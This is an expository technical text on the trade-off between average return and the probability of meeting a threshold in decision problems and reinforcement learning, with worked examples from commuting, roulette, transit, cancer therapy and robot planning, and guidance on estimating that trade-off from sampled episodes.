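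For very low thresholds, the price stays at 4.5 but the gain in reliability is close to zero. At a threshold of 0, the option with the highest average return already succeeds 99.87% of the time, so the investor would give up more than a third of the average return to remove a risk of about one in 740.

### Which conclusions need normal returns

Roy's ratio ranks options correctly whenever their return distributions have the same shape, such as the normal, and differ only in mean and spread. For any such shape, the switch occurs at the highest mean, because at ρ = 12 the ratio is zero for the option with that mean and negative for all others.

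The size of the price depends on the shape of the return distribution. Suppose the returns are uniformly distributed, with the same means and standard deviations. At a threshold of 6, the option with the best mean still succeeds 93.3% of the time. A uniform distribution has a lowest possible value, √3 standard deviations below the mean, so several options are now certain to return at least 6. The one with the highest mean has σ ≈ 3.34 and averages 11.78, which makes the price 0.22, compared with 2 for normal returns. At a threshold of 0, the price is zero instead of 4.5, because even the option with the best mean can never return less than about 5. With normal returns, no option is certain to reach the threshold, so giving up more average return can still make success slightly more likely.

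If two options' return distributions have different shapes, Roy's ratio can fail to show which is more likely to meet the threshold. Suppose one option returns 10 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise, and another returns 8 with 90% probability and 18 otherwise. Both have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so Roy's ratio is the same for both at every threshold. Yet the second is more likely to return at least 8 (100% versus 90%), while the first is more likely to return at least 10 (90% versus 10%).

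In the commuting network, the ratio is higher for the policy that is late more often. With a limit of 40 minutes, it is 2.53 for taking the train and waiting as long as necessary, and 1.68 for waiting once and then going home to drive. Yet the first policy succeeds 99% of the time and the second 99.9%, and the second is also slightly faster on average. The second policy has the lower ratio because driving occasionally takes 71 minutes, which greatly increases the standard deviation but counts as just one late arrival.

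The switch from caution to risk-seeking can also occur elsewhere. In the two-step gamble, the threshold of 0 equals the best mean, but the price is 0.25, not zero. The agent can change its behaviour halfway through, so the switch depends on whether the return it still needs exceeds what it can expect to earn from that point, which is true only after a loss.

A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of falling short even when the shape of the return distribution is unknown. If the mean return is z standard deviations above the threshold, that chance is at most 1/(1 + z²). For z = 2, the limit is 20%, while the actual chance for normally distributed returns is 2.3%. Maximising the ratio z minimises the limit, but the policy that does this may not have the lowest actual chance of falling short.

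### Choosing a threshold

Often an airline, a contract or an employer sets the minimum, and the decision maker can't change it. The analyst should still calculate the price at nearby thresholds, because requirements are seldom exact to the minute. If the employee takes "about three quarters of an hour" to mean 44 minutes, the price is 4.33, but at 45 minutes it is 12.

Comparing nearby thresholds may also show that the requirement is worth renegotiating. If the employee has 45 minutes and must be certain to arrive on time, leaving home four minutes earlier extends the limit to 49 minutes. The average journey is then 6.8 minutes shorter, and the employee is still certain to arrive on time.

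If nobody has set a minimum, the decision maker can choose a probability and find the highest minimum attainable with that probability. Randour and colleagues call this a quantile query. For the employee, the lowest attainable limit is 31 minutes at 90%, 37 at 95% or 99%, 40 at 99.9% and 45 at 100%.

A threshold chosen in this way is the highest minimum that any policy can meet with the given probability, so few policies meet it and the price can be unusually high. For the commuter, when the required probability is 100%, this threshold is exactly where the price peaks, and loosening it by four minutes would more than halve the price.

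In the smooth example, Roy's ratio equals 4 − σ at the best σ, so for thresholds between 4.5 and 36 the price is half the square of the ratio. An investor who chooses the highest minimum attainable with 90% probability gives up 0.82 in average return, compared with 1.35 at 95% and 2.71 at 99%. The price can therefore rise quickly with the level of confidence, though these figures depend on the assumed means as well as on normality.

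One threshold may not be enough if, for example, an employer tolerates a few arrivals after 40 minutes but none after an hour. Without randomising, the fastest policy with at least a 95% chance of arriving within 40 minutes averages 37 minutes, but it can take 75. If the journey must also never exceed 60 minutes, the fastest policy is to wait up to three times and then cycle, which averages 37.33 minutes, only 20 seconds more. If the employee may randomise, the first condition alone allows an average of 35.2 minutes, and the second adds 2.1 minutes because it rules out driving, which made the random mixture fast.

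Randour and colleagues also consider requirements on different quantities. In their example, a traveller wants at least 80% of journeys to take no more than 40 minutes and at least half to cost no more than 10 dollars. A taxi meets only the first condition. The bus takes 30 minutes and costs 3 dollars, but departs only 70% of the time, so relying on it meets only the second. Trying the bus once and then taking a taxi meets both. So does choosing between them at home by tossing a weighted coin that picks the bus three times in five.

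Several time limits for the same journey are not much harder to handle than one, because a single record of the time used so far is enough to check them all. With several quantities, the augmented state must track each one, and its size can grow exponentially with their number. The best policy may also have to randomise. Another kind of requirement is that the return fall within a range, such as a delivery that must arrive after 30 minutes but before 40. Randour and colleagues cite work that handles any such combination of limits on one total, with a single required probability for the whole condition.

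### Averaging over every threshold

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids choosing a threshold by using all of them. For rewards between 0 and 1, its objective is

∫₀¹ log P(G > τ) dτ

Training for the average reward weights all thresholds equally. The logarithm divides each threshold's weight by the policy's current probability of exceeding it, so a threshold the policy exceeds once in a hundred attempts gets a hundred times the weight of one it always exceeds.

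In practice, the program makes several attempts at the same problem and, for each threshold, divides one unit of credit equally among the attempts that exceed it. Suppose three attempts score 0.2 and a fourth scores 1. All four share the credit for thresholds below 0.2, so each receives 0.05. The fourth also receives all the credit for the remaining thresholds, for a total of 0.85. This is 17 times the credit of each other attempt, although its score is only five times as high. The training method then subtracts the group's average credit from each attempt's credit, so attempts with below-average credit become less likely.

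Anyone using the method must still judge which returns matter. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that giving some thresholds more weight than others is equivalent to rescaling the reward, so weighting them equally means accepting the reward's existing scale. With equal weights, a firm that measured its results by revenue would get a different objective from one that used the logarithm of revenue.

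Nor does it protect a particular minimum. Suppose that a program can give a safe answer that always scores 0.6, or a bold one that scores 1 three times in ten and otherwise 0. The safe answer has the best average and always scores at least 0.5. But a program that never gave the bold answer would have no chance of exceeding 0.6, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If it gives the bold answer with probability x, the objective is

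0.6 · log(1 − 0.7x) + 0.4 · log(0.3x)

which is highest at x = 4/7. The average score then falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and the chance of scoring at least 0.5 falls from 100% to 60%. Someone who needed 0.5 would lose on both counts.

The published experiments show no such loss in average reward. They compare the method mainly with GRPO and RLOO, two standard algorithms that optimize average reward.

- In the first, a program draws a box around an object in a photograph, and its reward is the overlap with the correct box. The new method had a higher mean overlap than both standard algorithms, even with 16 training attempts per image against their 1,024. The difference was largest for very small or nearly full-frame objects, where the new method reached a mean of 0.49 and the others about 0.30.
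- In the second, a small model first learns from example paths and then practises finding its way through mazes. When it began practising with only about one shortest path in 10,000 attempts, the standard algorithms improved it very little, while the new method worked well with 16 attempts per maze. In a test that began at about one in 4,000, four attempts per maze were too few. When the model started with a success rate close to 1%, the differences in single-attempt success were small.
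- The third asks a model to click on the right part of a screen. Single-attempt success was similar to RLOO's. With several attempts, the new method did much better: the smaller of two models needed eight to match what RLOO achieved with 1,024. Each result comes from a single training run.
- In the fourth, a model rewrites programs to run faster. A correct program earns its speed-up as a reward, and an incorrect one earns nothing. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, which is safe but earns only 1. More than 98% of their answers were correct, and their average reward was just below 1. The new method produced fewer correct programs but averaged 2.92.

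The last result shows why these averages do not measure a price of reliability. In the programming task, V* must be at least 2.92, and the algorithms that trained for the average fell far short of it. The new method did better because it kept exploring after the others had settled on copying. It is not known how its average compares with that of a mean-optimal policy. Copying was still more reliable for a user who needs a correct program above all.

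In another test on the photographs, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares its method with programs rewarded only if the overlap exceeded a single threshold, either 0.5 or 0.75. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which each program's best guess exceeded a given overlap.

| Trained on | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
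| Threshold of 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| All thresholds | 78% | 63% | 39% |

The mean overlap is the area under the curve of these shares, so the table gives a rough estimate of how much is lost by training on the 0.5 threshold alone. The loss is about 0.11 compared with training on all thresholds, assuming the curves are straight between the published points, fall to zero at a perfect overlap and coincide below 0.5.

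Little of this loss comes from making the programs more reliable, because all three are about equally reliable at the 0.5 threshold. The loss is another result of the tie problem, because a reward that stops rising at the threshold is the same for an excellent box as for a barely acceptable one. Adding a small reward for the overlap itself would favour the better box while keeping the focus on 0.5.

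## How the price changes with the environment

Two people with equally demanding thresholds can face very different prices, because the price depends on how the environment pays out, how good the odds are, how many tasks there are, whether the decision maker can react to events, and how uncertain each option is. Each factor can be studied with a small calculation, but published experiments seldom measure both the gain in reliability and the loss in average return.

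### All-or-nothing rewards

If an episode's return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected return is the probability of success. The policy with the highest average return is therefore also the most likely to reach any minimum return above 0 and up to 1, so the price of reliability is zero. Many reinforcement learning problems, such as finding the way out of a maze, have this form.

The price can be positive when the reward depends on more than reaching the goal. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal but loses 0.01 for every step. A direct route takes 2 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a detour takes 10 steps and succeeds 95% of the time. The direct route averages 0.88 and the detour 0.85. The robot can meet a threshold of 0.5 only by reaching the goal, so the detour is more reliable and the price of choosing it is 0.03. If the penalty per step were less than 0.00625,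 the detour would also have the higher average and the price would be zero.

A price can also arise when the return is the total from several all-or-nothing attempts. Suppose an agent makes two attempts using one of two methods. With the independent method, each attempt has a separate 70% chance of success. With the linked method, both attempts succeed 60% of the time and otherwise both fail. The independent method averages 1.4 successes and the linked one 1.2. An agent that needs at least one success should choose the independent method, which gives it a 91% chance and the higher average. But an agent that needs two has a 49% chance with the independent method and a 60% chance with the linked one, so the price of the more reliable method is an average of 0.2 successes.

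### The odds

A gambler has 10 and needs 20. In a fair game, no bet changes the gambler's expected wealth, whatever the stake. If the stakes and the number of bets are limited, the gambler therefore ends with 10 on average under every strategy, and the price of reliability is zero at any threshold.

An American roulette wheel has 38 slots, 18 of them red, so a bet on red wins 47.4% of the time and loses one nineteenth of the stake on average. The policy with the highest average return is therefore not to play. The table compares two ways of trying to turn 10 into 20 by betting on red, either staking all 10 at once or betting 1 at a time until the gambler has 20 or nothing.

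| Game | One bet of 10: chance of success | Average loss | Bets of 1: chance of success | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American wheel (18 of 38 slots win) | 47.4% | 0.53 | 25.9% | 4.83 |
| European wheel (18 of 37 slots win) | 48.6% | 0.27 | 36.8% | 2.64 |
| Fair game | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The gambler who bets 1 at a time succeeds with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)¹⁰), where p is the chance of winning a bet and q the chance of losing it. On the American wheel this is much lower than p, because play lasts about 92 spins on average and the casino takes its share of every stake. Anyone who plays until they have 20 or nothing ends with an average of 20 times their chance of success, so each extra 1 of average loss lowers that chance by five percentage points.

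The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in the 1960s that, in an unfavourable game with even-money bets, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching a target than "bold play". A bold player always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. For a gambler who can only bet on red, the price of reliability is therefore 0.53.

A real roulette table also takes bets on single numbers, which pay 35 to 1 and have the same average loss per unit staked. The gambler can stake just enough on one number for a win to bring the total to 20, starting with about 0.29, and repeat this after each loss. The money covers 24 such bets, which together give a 47.3% chance of reaching 20. If they all lose, the gambler can put the last 0.34 on one number and, after a win, carry on in the same way from about 12. This raises the total chance of success to about 48.1%.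 The average loss falls to 0.38 because the gambler stops on reaching 20 and so stakes less than 10 on average. The price is therefore at most 0.38, provided the casino accepts such small stakes.

The advice reverses when the odds favor the gambler. If the gambler won 20 times out of 38, repeated bets of 1 would succeed 74% of the time, while a single bet of 10 would succeed only 53% of the time.

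### The number of tasks

Suppose a firm has n tasks and needs a total return of at least n. It can do each task in a safe way that always pays 1 or a risky way that pays 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the firm does every task the risky way and the results are independent, its total averages 1.2n with a standard deviation of 2√n. The required total of n is then 0.1√n standard deviations below the average. The table assumes the payments are normally distributed.

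| Number of tasks | Chance of reaching n by always taking the risk | Average given up by always playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.2 |
| 25 | 69% | 5 |
| 100 | 84% | 20 |
| 271 | 95% | 54 |
| 400 | 97.7% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 99.92% | 200 |

With 271 tasks or more, a firm that needs only 95% reliability gives up nothing, because the mean-optimal policy is already reliable enough. But success is certain only if the firm plays safe on every task, so the price of complete reliability is 0.2 per task regardless of the number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the firm would give up 200 in average return to remove a risk of failure of less than one in a thousand.

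A slightly lower threshold makes the price of certainty much lower. Suppose the firm needs only n − 10, and the risky way pays either 3.2 or −0.8 with equal probability (the same mean and standard deviation). The firm can then take a risk whenever it could still reach the threshold after a loss by playing safe from then on. Random walk theory shows that a firm following this rule has at most a 43% chance of ever having to stop taking risks. With 271 tasks, lowering the threshold by less than 4% therefore cuts the price from 54 to at most 23.

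These figures also depend on the tasks being independent. If half the variance of each risky task came from a shock that hit all of them together, such as a recession, always taking the risk would reach the threshold at most about 56% of the time, however many tasks there were. Adding tasks averages out the separate risks but not the shared one.

### Chances to react

A driver can choose a whole route before leaving or decide at each junction based on the time left. In *Tractable Pathfinding for the Stochastic On-Time Arrival Problem*, Niknami and Samaranayake (2014) point out that the best adaptive policy is always at least as reliable as the best fixed route, because an adaptive driver can follow the fixed route. Adapting can raise or lower the price of reliability.

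Suppose a trip begins with a stretch of road that takes 20 or 35 minutes with equal probability. The driver then takes either a motorway, which takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 50 on the fifth, or a back road, which always takes 35. The motorway averages 26 minutes, so always taking it gives the lowest average time for the whole trip, 53.5 minutes, even if the driver can choose after seeing how long the first stretch took.

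| Time limit | Most reliable fixed route | Its price | Most reliable adaptive policy | Its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Motorway (80%) | 0 | Back road after a fast start, motorway after a slow one (90%) | 4.5 |
| 75 minutes | Back road (100%) | 9 | Motorway after a fast start, back road after a slow one (100%) | 4.5 |

With a limit of 60 minutes, a driver who can react has a better chance of arriving on time, but gives up 4.5 minutes to get it. This driver takes the back road after a fast start, because after a slow start it would take too long. With a limit of 75 minutes, the back road already guarantees arriving on time. A driver who can react needs it only after a slow start, when a jam on the motorway would make them late, and this halves the price.

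Niknami and Samaranayake use the adaptive policy to find the best fixed route. Their program builds routes link by link from the starting point. It scores each unfinished route by the chance of arriving in time if the driver follows it to its end and then switches to the best adaptive policy. The program always extends the unfinished route with the highest score. No completed version of a route can beat that route's score, so the first route to reach the destination is the best.

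Niknami and Samaranayake tested the program on 10,000 trips in San Francisco and 1,000 in Luxembourg. Extending the routes usually took less time than computing the adaptive policy. They describe the policy's reliability as "quite often" an accurate bound on that of the best fixed route, which suggests that reacting during the trip adds little reliability on many road trips. However, they report computing times, not the difference in reliability or the average travel times.

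### The spread of outcomes

A slower route can be more reliable only if it is also steadier, at least when the time limit is longer than the faster route's average. Suppose that travel times are roughly normal and the limit exceeds that average by z standard deviations. The slower route then has a better chance only if its extra average time is less than

z × (σ_fast − σ_slow)

where the two σ's are the standard deviations of the routes. If no route varies much, there is little to gain from a steadier one.

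In Farhi's grid of roads, each link has a random average travel time between 1 and 5 units and a random standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. A route between opposite corners has at least eight links. If delays on different links are independent, an eight-link route has a standard deviation between 0.28 and 1.41. When the faster of two such routes arrives in time 95% of the time, the deadline is z = 1.645 standard deviations above its average travel time. The slower route can then take at most 1.9 units longer on average and still be more reliable. But the average travel times of two randomly chosen eight-link routes with no link in common differ by nearly 4 units on average.

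The fastest route on such a grid will therefore often be the most reliable too, so choosing reliability will add little or no average travel time. Farhi interprets the change of direction at the central junction as a switch to a longer but more reliable route. By the same calculation, with four links left, the longer route can take at most 1.3 extra units at the 95% level. Multiplying all the standard deviations by ten would raise the limit for the full trip to almost 19 units and make the grid a much better test of how much extra time a driver must accept for reliability. By comparison, the motorway to the airport takes 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes.

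### Gains on public transport

Unlike drivers, bus passengers can gain by letting a vehicle pass and waiting for a better one. Liu, Blandin and Samaranayake (2018), in *Stochastic on-time arrival problem in transit networks*, compute the policy that gives a passenger the best chance of arriving within a time budget. They compare it with choosing the lines in advance to minimize expected travel time. In a small network with three lines and three stations, the adaptive policy raises the chance of arriving in time by up to 23 percentage points. Liu and colleagues do not report its average travel time.

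The paper gives 22.5 minutes as the budget for this largest difference, which does not fit its description of the network. The line with the lowest expected time runs every 10 minutes and takes about 10 minutes to reach the destination, so a passenger who waits for it almost always arrives within 22.5 minutes. The paper also tests a budget of 12.5 minutes, which fits well and may be the one intended.

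The comparison also mixes two effects, because the adaptive passenger has both a different goal and more freedom to react. A simplified network separates them. It leaves out the slowest line and fixes the riding times at their averages, about 9.9 minutes on line 1 and 7.7 on line 2. The wait is equally likely to be any length up to 10 minutes for line 1 and up to 15 minutes for line 2.

| Rule | Chance of arriving within 12.5 minutes | Average time (minutes) |
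|---|---|---|
| Wait for line 1 | 26% | 14.9 |
| Board whichever line comes first | 48% | 13.0 |
| Do the same, but let line 1 pass when only line 2 could still arrive in time | 50% | 13.6 |

Almost all of the gain comes from being willing to board either line, which also shortens the average trip by 1.8 minutes. Aiming for the budget instead of the lowest average adds only 1.6 points and lengthens the average trip by about 0.6 minutes. Those 0.6 minutes are the price of reliability, because they compare passengers with the same freedom to react. Comparing the last rule with the first would make reliability appear to save time, because the difference includes the time saved by boarding either line.

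Liu and colleagues also studied 9,290 trips on a part of Chicago's bus network with 49 lines and 1,565 stations. They left out trips with exactly one direct line, where the two approaches would probably agree. For each trip, they recorded the largest gain at any budget between 10 and 45 minutes. That gain exceeded 5 percentage points on 19.6% of trips and 10 points on 7.6%, and was close to zero on most. A passenger with a fixed budget would usually gain less, because the budget with the largest gain differs from trip to trip.

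The gain was greatest when the budget was close to the expected travel time, and it almost disappeared when the budget was less than half or more than twice that time. It averaged about 2.5 points with a single line at the starting point and grew with the number of lines. Liu and colleagues took the timetable from published data but assumed how much travel times vary, and they warn that the results depend heavily on both.

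### A deadline with both averages

*Quantifying and managing uncertainty in piecewise-deterministic Markov processes* (2020) compares a mean-optimal policy with a deadline-optimal one in a problem small enough to solve by hand. The problem can be pictured as a boat that has to reach either bank of a channel one unit wide. The boat moves at a speed of 1.5 with the wind and 0.5 against it. The wind blows towards one of the banks and reverses at random, on average every 0.5 units of time. The boat starts 0.4 units from the left bank with the wind blowing to the right, and the deadline is 0.38 units of time.

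In 100,000 simulations, the deadline-optimal policy missed the deadline less often but took longer on average. It broke ties by choosing the action with the lowest expected time, as the definition of the price requires. The published comparison plots both averages without giving their values, so the values below come from solving the equations for this set-up.

| Policy | Chance of landing by 0.38 | Average time |
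|---|---|---|
| Fastest on average | 7% | 0.475 |
| Most reliable | 20% | 0.565 |

The price is 0.09 units of time, or 19% of the fastest policy's average, for a gain of about 13 percentage points.

The right bank is 0.6 away, so even with the wind behind it the boat takes a time of 0.40 to reach it, which is just too long. The left bank is nearer, and the boat can reach it in time if it spends no more than 0.17 sailing against the wind. The most reliable policy therefore steers left from the start in case the wind changes. The fastest policy steers right and turns back only if the wind changes while the boat is still close enough to the left bank.

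The loss in average return is so large partly because of where the deadline falls. A boat that steered right would meet a deadline of 0.40 at least 45% of the time.

### Simulated cancer treatment

Wang, Scott and Vladimirsky (2024), in *Threshold-awareness in adaptive cancer therapy*, apply the same approach to mathematical models of tumours. The cost of a treatment combines the amount of drugs used with the time taken, and the aim is to bring the tumour under control without exceeding a cost threshold. Their baseline is the treatment policy that would have the lowest cost if the tumour developed without randomness. They ran 100,000 simulations of each policy.

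| Tumour model | Cost threshold | Success with the baseline | Success with the threshold policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing cell types | 4.35 | Under 10% | 45.6% |
| Three competing cell types | 4.71 | 50% | 63.7% |
| Drug-sensitive and resistant cells | 60 | 19.6% | 39.8% |
| Drug-sensitive and resistant cells | 69.45 | 50% | 67.4% |

These gains are large, but we cannot tell what the threshold policies give up on average, because Wang and colleagues report no average costs for them. For the baseline, they report an average cost among successful treatments of 4.72 in one model and 70.5 in the other. The baseline is also not mean-optimal, because it ignores the randomness of the tumour. A mean-optimal policy might have had a better chance of staying below the threshold than the baseline, a lower average cost, or both.

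The average is hard to define when patients can die. Wang and colleagues treat the cost of a failed treatment as infinite, so any policy with any chance of failure has an infinite average cost. They consider the alternative, putting a finite cost on a patient's death, problematic for practical and ethical reasons. Averaging only over survivors avoids this problem, but the death rate then has to be reported alongside the average.

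One of their comparisons does show both the added cost and the gain in reliability, though for a different kind of reliability. From another starting point in the model with three cell types, giving the maximum dose throughout has the best chance of eventually stabilising the tumour, regardless of cost. Its average cost among successful treatments is 5.96, compared with 4.91 for the baseline. The baseline led to no deaths in 100,000 simulations, so the maximum dose adds 21% to the average cost for an improvement too small to detect. As with the commuter who insists on certainty, most of the price comes from reducing a tiny remaining risk.

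*Beyond Average Value Function in Precision Medicine* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for making the time between recurring medical events more likely to exceed a clinically important threshold. In numerical experiments, it achieves this more often than existing methods. However, it maximises a lower bound on the probability instead of the probability itself, so its policy may not be the most reliable one. The difference between its average return and the best possible average is therefore not necessarily the price of reliability.

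### Planning for robots

Studies of robot planning often produce a complete curve of average cost against risk. *Optimality and Robustness in Path-Planning Under Initial Uncertainty* (Qi, Dhillon and Vladimirsky, 2021) considers a rover that must drive to one of four destinations, with probabilities of 18%, 18%, 35% and 29%, but learns which one only after 0.4 units of time. Until then, it can move to a waypoint that shortens the expected journey. Once it learns its destination, it should have at least a 75% chance of getting there within another 0.365 units of time.

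The best solution is to choose at random between two waypoints, with probabilities of about 39% and 61%. These figures and the 25% limit on failure imply that the first waypoint fails in 36% of cases and the second in 18%. The first is too far from both of the two least likely destinations, and the second is too far from one of them. No plan can reduce the risk of failure below 18%, so the highest possible chance of arriving in time is 82%. Qi and colleagues plot the expected travel times but do not state them, so the curve shows that reliability lengthens the journey, but not exactly by how much.

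In this problem, the environment limits when the rover can react. In *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Vielmetti, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) test the value of reacting. A simulated robot has to cross a square area with eight pursuers, which may chase it when it comes near. The risk is the probability of being caught, and the cost combines travel time, control effort and the final distance from the goal. In 30 random environments, they compare plans that steer away from active pursuers with plans that only steer towards a series of waypoints, giving each planning program two minutes to find the best combinations of risk and cost.

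Vielmetti and colleagues score each curve by the share of all combinations of risk and cost, up to a fixed maximum cost, that are worse than some plan on the curve. The plans that reacted to pursuers scored 0.759 on average and the others 0.757, a difference well within the margin of error. The search method mattered more. Without a step that discards inferior plans during the search, the scores were 0.714 and 0.709, because the plans the program found had higher costs at the same levels of risk. An incomplete search can therefore make safety look more costly than it is.

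Reacting may still help someone who wants a very safe plan, even though the scores are similar. The score weights every level of risk from 0 to 100% equally, so plans with a risk below 1% account for only a hundredth of it. If reacting lowered the cost of those plans by a fifth of the maximum cost and changed nothing else, the score would rise by just 0.002, the difference that Vielmetti and colleagues found.

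## Estimating the price from episodes and reporting it

Most of the prices so far come from exact calculations, which need a known model that is small enough to solve. Without such a model, an analyst has to train one policy for the highest average return and another for the best chance of meeting the threshold, then estimate the price from sample episodes. The estimate can be wrong because the sample is unlucky or because either policy was poorly trained, and a larger sample only reduces the first kind of error.

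### Fixed policies and fresh episodes

The analyst should first stop all learning and switch off random exploration, then run both policies on new episodes. For each policy, the analyst should report the average return and the share of episodes that meet the threshold, both with intervals. The difference between the two average returns is the estimated price.

Figures logged during training are a poor basis for this estimate. Farhi plots the average travel time per link while the routing agent is learning, and the curve gradually falls. But the agent starts by choosing roads at random and explores less as training goes on, so part of the fall may come from fewer random turns. The average time per link also doesn't determine the average time per trip, because a route with quicker links may have more of them.

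### Sample sizes for the 40-minute commute

In the commuting network of Randour and colleagues, driving is fastest on average, and the most reliable way to arrive within 40 minutes is to take the train, wait once if it is late, and then go home and drive. Under the traffic probabilities used earlier, trip times have a standard deviation of about 13.3 minutes for driving and 1.6 minutes for the train policy. With n independent trips per policy, the 95% margin of error on the price is

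1.96 × √((13.3² + 1.6²) / n)

| Trips per policy | Estimated price (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 ± 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 ± 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 ± 0.3 |

A hundred trips are enough to show that the train policy is slower, but not to tell whether it adds two minutes or nearly seven. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trips.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from driving. An analyst limited to 2,000 simulated trips could run about 1,780 by car and 220 by train, which would reduce the margin from 0.83 to 0.65 minutes. However, 220 trips would give only a rough estimate of how often the train policy fails.

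Rare outcomes can also make a margin look smaller than it is. Nearly two thirds of the train policy's variance comes from a single outcome, a 78-minute journey that happens once in a thousand trips. Nine in ten samples of 100 trips don't include it, and their standard deviation is about 1 minute instead of 1.6. This has little effect on the margin here because driving varies much more. But if a reliable policy occasionally loses a great deal, a sample without such a loss makes the price look smaller and more certain than it is.

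### Failures too rare to count

Reliability close to 100% takes more trips to measure than the average does. The simpler policy of going home to drive as soon as the train is late succeeds 99% of the time, while the more reliable policy succeeds 99.9% of the time. In 1,000 trips, the simpler policy will lead to about 10 late arrivals and the more reliable one to about 1. In 100 trips, the expected numbers are 1 and 0.1, and there is a 40% chance that the more reliable policy will have at least as many late arrivals as the simpler one, usually because neither has any. With 1,000 trips for each policy, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

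Ten late arrivals in 1,000 trips give a 95% interval of 0.48% to 1.83% for the true rate, and one late arrival gives 0.003% to 0.56%. Testing the difference directly is better than checking whether these intervals overlap. They overlap slightly, yet if the policies were equally reliable, 11 late arrivals would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 1 only 1.2% of the time.

When a sample contains no failures, the usual margin of error, which is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero. A more sensible limit uses the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n episodes without a failure, the analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

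A hundred perfect trips show only that reliability is at least 97%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000 perfect trips, and a policy that is exactly 99.9% reliable would complete that many without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a good chance of passing such a test, a policy has to be much more reliable than the claim.

If the analyst knows what causes failures, measuring the parts separately is much more efficient. The train policy is late only if the train is delayed twice and traffic is then heavy, and each event has a 10% chance. A thousand observations of train delays and another thousand of traffic would measure each chance to within about 2 percentage points. Multiplying them gives a failure rate of about 0.1%, with a margin of 0.04 points. Observing a thousand complete trips, with one late arrival, would instead give a range for the failure rate that extends up to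 0.56%. Multiplying the chances gives the wrong rate if the events are connected, for example when snow delays trains and blocks roads on the same morning.

### Running both policies on the same mornings

In a simulation, the analyst can fix the traffic and train delays for each morning in advance, run both policies on that morning and average the differences. Anything that affects both policies equally then cancels out.

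This helps more when the policies have more in common. The train policy uses the roads on only one morning in a hundred, so sharing the traffic reduces the margin from 0.83 to 0.82 minutes. The benefit is much larger in the earlier example where a first stretch of 20 or 35 minutes leads to a choice between a motorway and a back road. Both routes include the first stretch, and sharing it lowers the variance of the difference from 256.5 to 144, so the same precision takes 44% fewer trips.

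Random events have to stay attached to the same place and time in both simulations. Starting both from the same random seed does not guarantee this, because policies that make different choices may use the random numbers in a different order. The same number could then determine the traffic for one policy and a train delay for the other.

Paired results also need a paired analysis. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares settings task by task, counting successes over repeated runs. It applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. This kind of test can show that a change is systematic, but the analyst needs the average difference and its interval to measure how much average return the change gives up.

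### Choosing and scoring on the same episodes

Suppose an analyst trains 20 policies, tests each on 100 episodes and keeps the one that meets the threshold most often. If all 20 have a true reliability of 95%, the chosen policy will meet the threshold in 98.6% of its test episodes on average, because the selection favours the policy with the luckiest episodes.

The baseline has the same problem. Suppose that 20 policies have the same true average and that their trip times vary as much as driving times do. If each policy is averaged over 100 trips, the best of the 20 averages will be about 2.5 minutes too fast. If the analyst uses that policy and its average as the baseline, a true price of 4.3 minutes will appear to be 6.8.

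Choosing the reliable policy in this way can have the opposite effect, making the price look smaller. Lucky trips tend to be short as well as punctual, so the selected policy's average also looks too good. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The solution is to choose policies, or saved versions of one policy, on one set of episodes and report their results on another. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) avoided choosing among saved versions by evaluating the last one from each training run. Analysts should also set the threshold before looking at the results, because if they pick the most impressive of ten thresholds, part of its advantage will be due to luck.

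### Training failure that looks like a price

Fresh episodes give a fair estimate of how two particular policies perform, but neither may be the best of its kind. Let R* be the highest average return among the most reliable policies, so that the price is V* − R*. If the trained baseline averages B and the trained reliable policy averages R, the measured difference is

B − R = price + (R* − R) − (V* − B)

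The estimated price is too high if the reliable policy earns less than it should, and too low if the baseline does.

Both errors are easy to produce in the commuting network. With a limit of 60 minutes, an agent that has only learned to cycle is never late and averages 45 minutes, so the price appears to be 12 minutes. An agent that tries the train first is also never late, and the true price is about 4.3 minutes. With a limit of 40 minutes, suppose the agent meant to be fastest has learned to take the train and wait as long as necessary. It averages 37.33 minutes and the most reliable policy averages 37.30, so reliability appears to save two seconds.

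An experiment by Ávila Pires and colleagues shows training errors of this kind. Their agent had to reach an exit on a 16-cell grid in as few steps as possible while collecting at least a required return. The grid had no randomness, so the best behaviour is easy to work out. The objective penalised the size of any shortfall, not the probability of one, and each missing point of return counted as much as 50 steps.

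When the required returns were 3, 2 and 1, the agent collected 3.62, 2.47 and 1.41 on average and took longer than necessary. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspected that the agent's estimates of future returns were inaccurate, and that the heavy penalty made it too cautious even when the errors were small. To test this, they trained agents with a penalty of 500, which should hardly affect a perfect agent.

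| Required return | Steps needed by the best policy | Average steps, penalty of 50 | Average steps, penalty of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most 10 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| 2 | At most 9 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | At most 8 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| −7 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

The agents with the heavier penalty took longer in every case and overshot the targets by even more. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because a heavier penalty could also make learning harder in other ways.

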